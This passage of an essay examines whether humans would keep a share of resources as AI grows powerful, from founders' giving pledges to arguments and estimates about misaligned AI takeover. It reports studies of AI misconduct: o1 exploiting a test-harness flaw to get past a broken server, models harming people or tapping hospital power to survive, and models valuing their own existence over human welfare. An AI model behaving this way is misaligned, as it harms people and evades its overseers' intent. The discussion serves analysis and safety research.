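These calculations assume that the cost of living stays the same, an assumption that is weakest for land. Alexander himself expects land on Earth to become much more valuable as the economy grows, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

Suppose 30% of what people need to buy is land and energy, including those used for housing and food, and everything else keeps its present price. The table shows the living standard each share would buy after the economy grows a hundredfold, as a multiple of today's world average.

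| Share given | Land and energy prices unchanged | Land and energy cost 10 times as much | Land and energy cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

If land and energy prices rise as fast as the economy, growth alone won't keep people who live on gifts out of poverty. Even if everything else became free, a 2% share would buy them about 7% of today's average living standard. Only a larger share would help, and keeping them at today's average would take about 30%, more than the United States now redistributes through government and charity combined.

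The last column is probably too pessimistic. People could live in smaller homes or move to places where land is cheap, and AI might help produce far more energy. As long as land and energy prices rise more slowly than the economy, enough growth eventually makes up for a small share, but renters could wait a long time for that. Families who own their homes would be much safer, and could even become rich by selling. Owning a small piece of land may therefore protect people better in this future than a promise of cash.

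### If the givers leave some people out

Americans give only about a twentieth of their donations to international causes. If donations grew a hundredfold from their 2025 level, and that share and the population stayed the same, domestic causes would receive about $170,000 a year for each American. International causes would receive about $400 a year for each person elsewhere, and government aid at its 2025 share of income would add nearly as much again.

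So the optimists' conclusion is fairly safe for citizens of a country that owns powerful AI, if prices stay under control, but not for everyone else. With millionfold growth, even $400 would become about $4 million, and the exclusion would hardly matter for basic needs. But people left out completely would get nothing at any growth rate. Kuwait's Bidoon receive much less than citizens, although the country could easily afford to treat them equally. A universal income would also need rules about who counts as a citizen, and a government could use those rules to exclude people in the same way.

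### What AI's new fortunes have promised

AI has already created fortunes large enough to give early evidence of how their owners behave. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Three weeks earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had based that lower estimate on the last private share price.

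If the founders keep this promise, they will be far more generous than most billionaires before them. In its own filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Nobody has decided when the founders will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also cannot sell most of their shares yet, so it is too early to blame them for not having paid.

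The company has separately put 5% of its shares into a fund. OpenAI, its main rival, has a much older nonprofit arm, now called the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, gives the amount it has approved since then.

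| Commitment | Approximate value | Conditions | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cofounders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding | No schedule yet |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company owns the fund | No schedule yet |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Most shares locked up until about spring 2027 | Little can move yet |
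| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | A nonprofit holds the shares and share rights | $41 million in 2025 and several hundred million dollars since |

Together these come to about $420 billion, or roughly $50 per person alive. The total moves with share prices, and very little of it has reached anyone. The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 were about 0.02% of its year-end assets, although it took its present form only that October. It has approved $1 billion in the past eight months, about 0.6% of those assets. Anthropic has also promised smaller sums from separate funds, including $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of that has gone to a food bank and other local groups.

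Anthropic's fund is unusual because its stake can grow in value faster than the company. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. If each rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold increase would allow five additions and bring the fund from 5% to 15% of the company. The fund would then be worth 30 times as much as at the start, an income elasticity of about 1.5. But the board does not have to make these additions. The Robinson treaties also promised payments that would grow, and the Crown stopped raising them when nobody could make it continue.

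The company says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", and it mentions harm to workers from AI as one reason for bolder approaches. Such distributions would be closer to a transfer to an economically irrelevant group than most philanthropy is, but the company would choose the group.

### Public funds and a rich underclass

A public fund would give people a claim that does not depend on the founders' plans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one for the United States in 2021. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value. The fund would pay every adult citizen yearly. The land tax matters because it would raise more money when land became harder to afford. But the plan covers only American citizens, and Congress has not adopted it.

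In 2020, researchers at Oxford led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed a contract instead, called the Windfall Clause. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world economy. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing. Signing would be very expensive for a company that already had them, so the best time to ask is before anyone knows which company will earn the profits.

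Even a good outcome might leave most people permanently far behind the owners. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group recommends this future rather than predicting it. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan starts from a world heading for either destruction or permanent rule by technology oligarchs. In the plan's epilogue, everyone is rich by the standards of 2026, but people can trade their claims on resources in space for assets on Earth, and those who were wealthy before AGI permanently hold much more of space than everyone else.

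Defenders of such an outcome can say that few people would refuse a long, healthy life because somebody else owned a thousand galaxies. Critics answer that the inequality could extend beyond luxuries to lifespan. If energy can run minds or extend lives, a person with a thousand times the energy might live a thousand times as long. This also weakens the hope that owners will run out of good uses for their money. In the model of one giver, people give a larger share as they get richer if their own spending loses value quickly. But if each additional star buys an owner more years of life, the value of their own spending may never fall that quickly.

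Critics also object to letting people sell their claims. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small number of people controlled much of the industry. After 1887, many Native Americans similarly lost the plots that the government had assigned to them. Congress did better in Alaska in 1971, when it gave Native people shares in new corporations that owned the land and restricted the sale of those shares. Most of these corporations still belong to Native shareholders.

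A ban on selling would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, and a person who badly needs money now may resent it. A less strict option is to leave most resources unassigned, so that later generations can divide them under different rules. Either change would also reduce the pressure to get rich before AGI arrives. People who believe their position will soon be fixed forever have a strong reason to take risks, including with safety.

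### What would be different this time

Workers displaced by machines in the past were nearly always a minority. If AI replaces most workers, the displaced will be a majority in every democracy and will still have their votes, which is a major advantage over the handloom weavers. Displaced workers have done best when they shared a risk with most other voters, and most voters would share this one. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax large fortunes once the economy no longer needed capitalists' efforts and voters had to watch "immortal unemployed plutocrats" living above them.

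Timing could spoil this advantage. AI will probably not replace everyone at once, so the first people to lose their jobs may be too few to win an election. Alexander accepts that they could have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to make small gifts valuable. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold. At 30% a year it takes about 18 years, which is still a long time to live without wages. Faster growth would shorten the wait but also give voters less time to act before they lost other kinds of leverage.

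Governments have always needed people to enforce their orders, and those people could refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined the revolt instead, and the Tsar fell within days. Soldiers and police officers have family and neighbours among the people they are told to control. Machines that could police a country on their own would remove this protection. A few people could then ignore an election, and the majority would have no practical way to enforce the result.

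Mistakes might also become harder to undo. Native tribes in Washington State lost most of their salmon for decades but won much of it back in 1974, because judges and officials had changed and the treaty was still in force. Past elites eventually died, divided their estates among their children or lost wars. If AI medicine greatly extended the owners' lives and AI security kept them safe, these things might no longer happen. It would also take much longer before anybody could hold donors to a promise to give at death.

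### Goodwill or law

The advantage of relying on goodwill is that generous owners can act quickly and help people whom no law covers. MacKenzie Scott, for example, has given away money faster than most governments could budget it. Foreigners have the most reason to hope for such owners, because voters in AI-rich countries will probably favor laws that benefit themselves. But a group that depends on goodwill also needs the next owner to be generous, and billionaires with similar fortunes have given very different amounts.

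A legal claim is better if it outlasts the leverage that won it, as the fishing treaties did and the Cherokee's court victory did not. The record suggests that people should ask for a share of AI profits or land value rather than a fixed sum, which can become worthless, as it did under the Robinson treaties. It also suggests that payments should be automatic, because Alaska's governor could halve a dividend that depended on yearly decisions.

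OpenAI's history shows how easily such a claim can disappear. The company used to limit investors' returns to at most 100 times what they put in, with all further profits going to its nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be. Investors disliked the limit, and OpenAI removed it when it reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept control of the company and received a stake of about a quarter.

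Whether this change hurts the public depends on how large the profits become. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the old limit, so they could take at most $1 trillion. If total profits were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule but would get $250 billion with a quarter of the shares. If profits were $100 trillion, it would have received $99 trillion under the old rule but would now get $25 trillion. The new arrangement is therefore better for the public if AI is only a very good business, but far worse if AI takes over most of the economy, which is when people would need the money most.

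Enforcing any claim will also depend on whose orders the AI systems follow. In early 2025, Alexander suggested that the American government check companies' written instructions to their models and ask for a rule that its orders come before the company's. He thought companies would agree easily while the question still seemed unimportant. Such a rule would help a government collect taxes from companies more powerful than itself. But it would also give that government an obedient police force, so the rule would need limits that courts and legislatures could enforce against both the president and the company.

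## What the record predicts if AIs hold the power

When AI systems obey a company or a government, other people can sometimes outvote, shame or persuade the humans in charge. If the systems instead took orders from nobody and controlled the machines, the energy and the weapons, they could become far richer than any human owner, and people would have little or no leverage over them. Some people are still relaxed about this because they think the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would hardly need Earth.

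### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works out what leaving Earth alone would cost. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors. To let daylight reach Earth, it would have to leave a gap. If R is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres), the gap would take up this share of the shell:

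πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The superintelligence would therefore give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but he would do it because he wanted the cookie, and his wealth would explain almost none of the decision. Similarly, in the model of one giver, a giver who places no weight on the recipient gives nothing at any level of wealth.

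The comparison is consistent with Arnault giving to charity. Yudkowsky claims only that someone who doesn't care about doing something has no reason to do it just because it takes few resources, and this seems right. It also means that the size of the solar system matters little if an AI does care, because the bodies of 8 billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

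An unambitious AI might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious ones, because persistence is useful. For example, in one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing software, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. Even if most AIs were unambitious, a single ambitious one could take the sunlight the others left.

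### Why trade may not pay for a person's upkeep

People could try to buy their sunlight. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to make. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that this principle, called comparative advantage, determines who should do which task but does not guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on.

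Suppose a person can make 10 bricks a day and an AI's machine can make 1,000. The AI would rather use the machine to design chips, so it is willing to get its bricks from people. Ten bricks save it 1% of a machine's day, so they are worth 1% of what the machine could produce by designing chips all day. Suppose also that the person lives on land and energy that the AI could use to earn $20 a day.

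| | Machines are scarce | Machines are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a day of machine time | $3,000 | $500 |
| Value of the person's bricks to the AI | $30 | $5 |
| Value of the person's land and energy to the AI | $20 | $20 |
| AI's gain from letting the person stay | $10 | −$15 |

The person has a comparative advantage in bricks in both columns. If their land is secure, they can live on it and earn a little extra by selling bricks. But if the AI can take the land, it will once it has built enough machines, because it then gives up $5 worth of bricks for $20 worth of land and energy. The second column probably understates the AI's incentive to take the land, since more machines would compete for land and energy and make both more valuable.

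*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo compared trading with being left alone, which assumes each side can refuse to trade, and that this assumption fails when AIs hold the power. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, it might still have been efficient for the Portuguese to make wine, but they would have received only what the dictator chose to give them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade adds no security for people who do not already have some other protection. Whether American settlers raided or traded also depended on relative strength.

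*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives the optimists' reasons for thinking that people will not lose their economic value as horses did. The first is that people can use new technology. The second is that people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make. If AIs own themselves, only the first reason remains, and it helps only if adding a person to the new tools increases output by enough to cover that person's upkeep.

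### Thompson's self-interested superintelligence

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful, arguing in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) that even an AI that cares nothing for people may not take everything from them. In his example, the AI wants people's zinc to make paperclips. It buys the zinc while governments can still punish theft. When it is too strong to punish, it takes only part of what people have, because they may still be able to flee to a rival AI that takes less.

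If there is no rival, the AI can still gain by taxing people and leaving them enough to keep working. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year from people with no reason to work hard, and T the yearly tax. Let δ be the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's. It chooses the tax if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, s at 20 and T at 60, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

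Even an AI with only one chance to take the zinc might have to pay in advance, because people could refuse to mine more than they needed, and the AI cannot steal unmined zinc. Thompson accepts that some of these outcomes are grim and that the AI might enslave people, but expects a patient owner to feed its slaves and give them medical care if that makes them more productive. Farmers feed and shelter their animals for much the same reason.

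All of this depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson argues in a footnote that it would, because its own time would be too valuable to spend on mundane work. The first column of the brick example shows this case, which no longer holds if the AI can cheaply build more machines. Thompson's model also leaves out the option of using people's land without them. Suppose the AI could earn nothing for a year while it replaced people with machines, and then earn 90 a year. The table shows the total value of each plan to the AI, with later years discounted as shown in the first column.

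| δ | Take everything at once | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 86 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 130 | 150 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 280 | 600 | 810 |

An impatient AI plunders people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. So once machines can make better use of people's land, the patience that protects people in Thompson's model puts them in danger.

The other protections also fail if human output is worthless. Rival AIs would have no reason to welcome refugees, and people could not threaten anyone by refusing to work. Thompson says a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal but might do great damage, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would try harder to do so if the damage were greater. But needing to pay does not give people anything the AI wants. A contributor to *Comparative advantage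 and AI* observes that bargaining without leverage may get the weaker side nothing better than a painless death.

Thompson's argument is most useful for a period when AIs already have a lot of power but still need human miners, electricians and factory workers. People could then bargain for protections, but they would need some way to enforce them later.

### Slight kindness

People with nothing to sell would depend on goodwill. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in online exchanges in 2023 that very little of it might be enough. He estimated that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. For scale, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Slight kindness, a very small preference for letting weaker beings live as they wish, could therefore outweigh the gain. Christiano thinks people collectively would spend far more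 than a millionth of their resources on whatever weak beings they met.

A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, which is nearly 20 times all the energy people use today but less than a four-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that gave people this much energy could keep them comfortable in enclosed habitats while the planet around them went dark. A billionth of the Sun's output would be about twice the sunlight Earth receives.

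Christiano gives several reasons why an AI might be slightly kind. Humans, the only highly intelligent beings we know of, are slightly kind even though evolution was not directed towards kindness. An AI may also have a messy collection of preferences, which makes it more likely that at least one favours people. Companies train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well. Slight kindness would also hardly affect an AI's performance, so training would do little to remove it.

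According to Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a series of accidents that machine learning is very unlikely to repeat. For example, early humans had to trade favours, and they understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that if kindness has ten separate causes, it looks less like an accident, and some of those causes may have counterparts in AI training. But he accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if training made kindness a serious handicap for long enough. Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, which is weak evidence either way, so their kindness supports Christiano's doubt that extinction is nearly certain more than it supports confidence that AIs will be kind.

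Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that an AI could care about weaker beings in a way that does people no good. It might grant people's wishes literally, including those that would ruin them. It might also prefer to use the few resources it would set aside for humans on something similar that it liked better. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings who understood friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to turn people into something else.

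Christiano answers that ordinary kindness involves asking. If the recipients hate the help, a kind person tries something else or leaves them alone. People have not always done this. Canada's residential schools took Indigenous children from their families in the name of educating them, and dog lovers have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. But Brazil's government has a policy of leaving isolated peoples in the Amazon alone, partly because earlier contact killed so many of them. The exchange persuaded Soares that an AI was somewhat more likely than he had thought to keep people alive and reshape them, though he considers some such outcomes as bad as death.

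### Other ways people could die

Christiano puts the chance that AIs taking power would kill billions of people at about 50%, but thinks indifference is one of the less likely causes. He worries more about war between AIs. A peaceful AI society would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days to protect people, but one side in a war could lose a large share of everything there is to win. Weaker AIs might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because they had no other sure way to stay in power. And an AI might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre.

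Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. It also gives rough estimates of an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, either because they care or because they expect some other civilisation to reward them, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together, these imply about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

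Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take power, with a 25% chance of extinction. These estimates include deaths from the takeover itself and from deliberate killing. Redwood calls the notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would cut the 70% to about 10% if the other numbers stayed the same. Much of the disagreement about survival therefore comes from the estimate of whether AIs would care at all, which nobody yet knows how to check.

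### While Earth is all there is

Sparing people would take a billionth of an AI's resources if it had many stars. An AI that had just taken power would have one planet, where people would be using much of the good land and most of the electricity. Enough basic food to keep everyone alive costs very roughly 1% of world output today. For that share to fall to a billionth, the economy would have to grow ten-million-fold, or double about 23 times. This would take 23 years if it doubled every year and about two years if it doubled every month. Until then, people would need the AI to be more than slightly kind, or to be patient.

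A patient AI would find the loss from protecting people tiny from the start, compared with everything it expected ever to own. But if an AI valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its whole future by 1%, which is ten million times a billionth. Redwood Research lists this kind of impatience among the cases in which a small motive to protect people fails. Another is an industrial race in which any AI that stops to protect them falls behind.

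People could also die from pollution or waste heat even if no AI wanted their land. Christiano considers such industrial damage a more likely danger than the loss of sunlight. Redwood Research warns that a slightly kind AI might let the oceans boil and keep people alive in shelters, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

### How far the comparisons with Native Americans and animals hold

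How much AIs would give up by sparing humans is probably the best guide the human record offers to whether they would do so. Officials removed most of the Cherokee from valuable land in Georgia but far fewer Native people from Michigan, where settlers had less to gain. AIs could also harm humans out of indifference, just as most people who destroyed wild animals' habitats had nothing against the animals.

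The comparison with wildlife is discouraging for anyone who relies on slight kindness, because even fairly strong goodwill has not protected animals from people's competing interests. People spend about 0.2% of world output on protecting and restoring nature, two billion times the share in Christiano's example. Wildlife has still declined steeply, largely because people wanted the land.

Unlike settlers, AIs might be able to expand onto asteroids and other planets, which have no inhabitants, as far as anyone knows, and may be easier places to build on a very large scale. New England's forests grew back once its stony hills were no longer worth ploughing. If space became easy to use early enough, Earth might likewise be spared because it was not worth exploiting, though an AI that wanted every available resource would eventually take Earth's too.

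People also have a part in forming the values of AIs, whereas cows had none in forming the values of farmers. Companies train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing and then towards values the companies have chosen. People can also explain what they want, which should make it easier to help them in ways they would accept. But human sympathy evolved in animals that raise helpless young, and nobody knows whether training gives an AI anything like it or only teaches it to behave in ways people approve of. Settlers had that sympathy and belonged to the same species as the peoples they drove out, but this often made little difference.

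### How current models weigh human welfare

Experiments on existing AI models provide more direct evidence. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models the role of a manager with a target to meet. Each model had to choose between an option that met the target but harmed some people, for example through minor injuries, and a safe option that missed the target. In a second set of cases, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The table shows how often models passed up the harmful option. The second column includes a few cases without a clear answer.

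| Model | When it would harm people | When it would damage objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% |

The models that harmed people usually recognised the harm, since their judgements of it matched those of human raters, but they gave it too little weight. Some of the restraint that makes Claude Sonnet 4 look the kindest may have been general caution, because it protected furniture almost as readily as people. The gap between the two columns is a better sign of concern for people in particular, though it can only be small for a model that nearly always chooses the safe option.

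*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came closer to testing whether plenty makes AIs kinder. Four copies of the same model each used one unit of power per turn and had to survive for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that, according to their instructions, supplied human hospitals and homes. In some versions they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

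Two of the eleven models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, almost never tapped the grid. Copies of Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was plentiful. Abundance reduced the harm by more than a third, but this model still took power from hospitals when it didn't need to. Six of the eleven models did not change their behaviour significantly with the amount of power available. As with billionaires, differences between individual givers mattered more than wealth.

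*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that AI agents in another simulation often shared resources when they had plenty, but that larger models attacked other agents at rates above 80% when resources were extremely scarce. This shows little about how the models would treat people, but it adds to the worry about the early years of AI rule.

It is hard to tell how much weight any model places on people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred models' values from many choices between outcomes and found that some models valued their own existence above human well-being. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences among 50 such outcomes, including saved human lives and the model's own preservation, and found that the preferences changed across five contexts in which people might use the models. A model may therefore have no single α that researchers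 could measure once and rely on.

Newer models also show some concern for other AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five models in seven settings and found the most concern in Claude Opus 4.8. It was the most likely to support a distressed subagent (an AI working under its direction) and to give AIs in its experiments a way to leave. A subagent has little leverage over the model that directs it, so this concern looks somewhat like Christiano's slight kindness. But AIs that care about each other might also cooperate against people. The study mentions the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of dangerous cooperation, though it is unclear whether the agents' regard for one another played any part.

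Good behaviour in these tests may not last in stronger models. Models that depend on people's approval have a reason to treat people well, whatever the models care about, and that reason would disappear if they took power. Yudkowsky adds that we cannot conclude that somebody doesn't want to rule the universe when nobody has ever offered it to them. Even current models' restraint can be fragile. When Simhi and colleagues added a prompt stressing the importance of the goal, some models' rate of avoiding harm to people fell by more than ten percentage points. Companies are training models to pursue harder goals for longer, which could have a similar effect unless they reward concern for people just as strongly.
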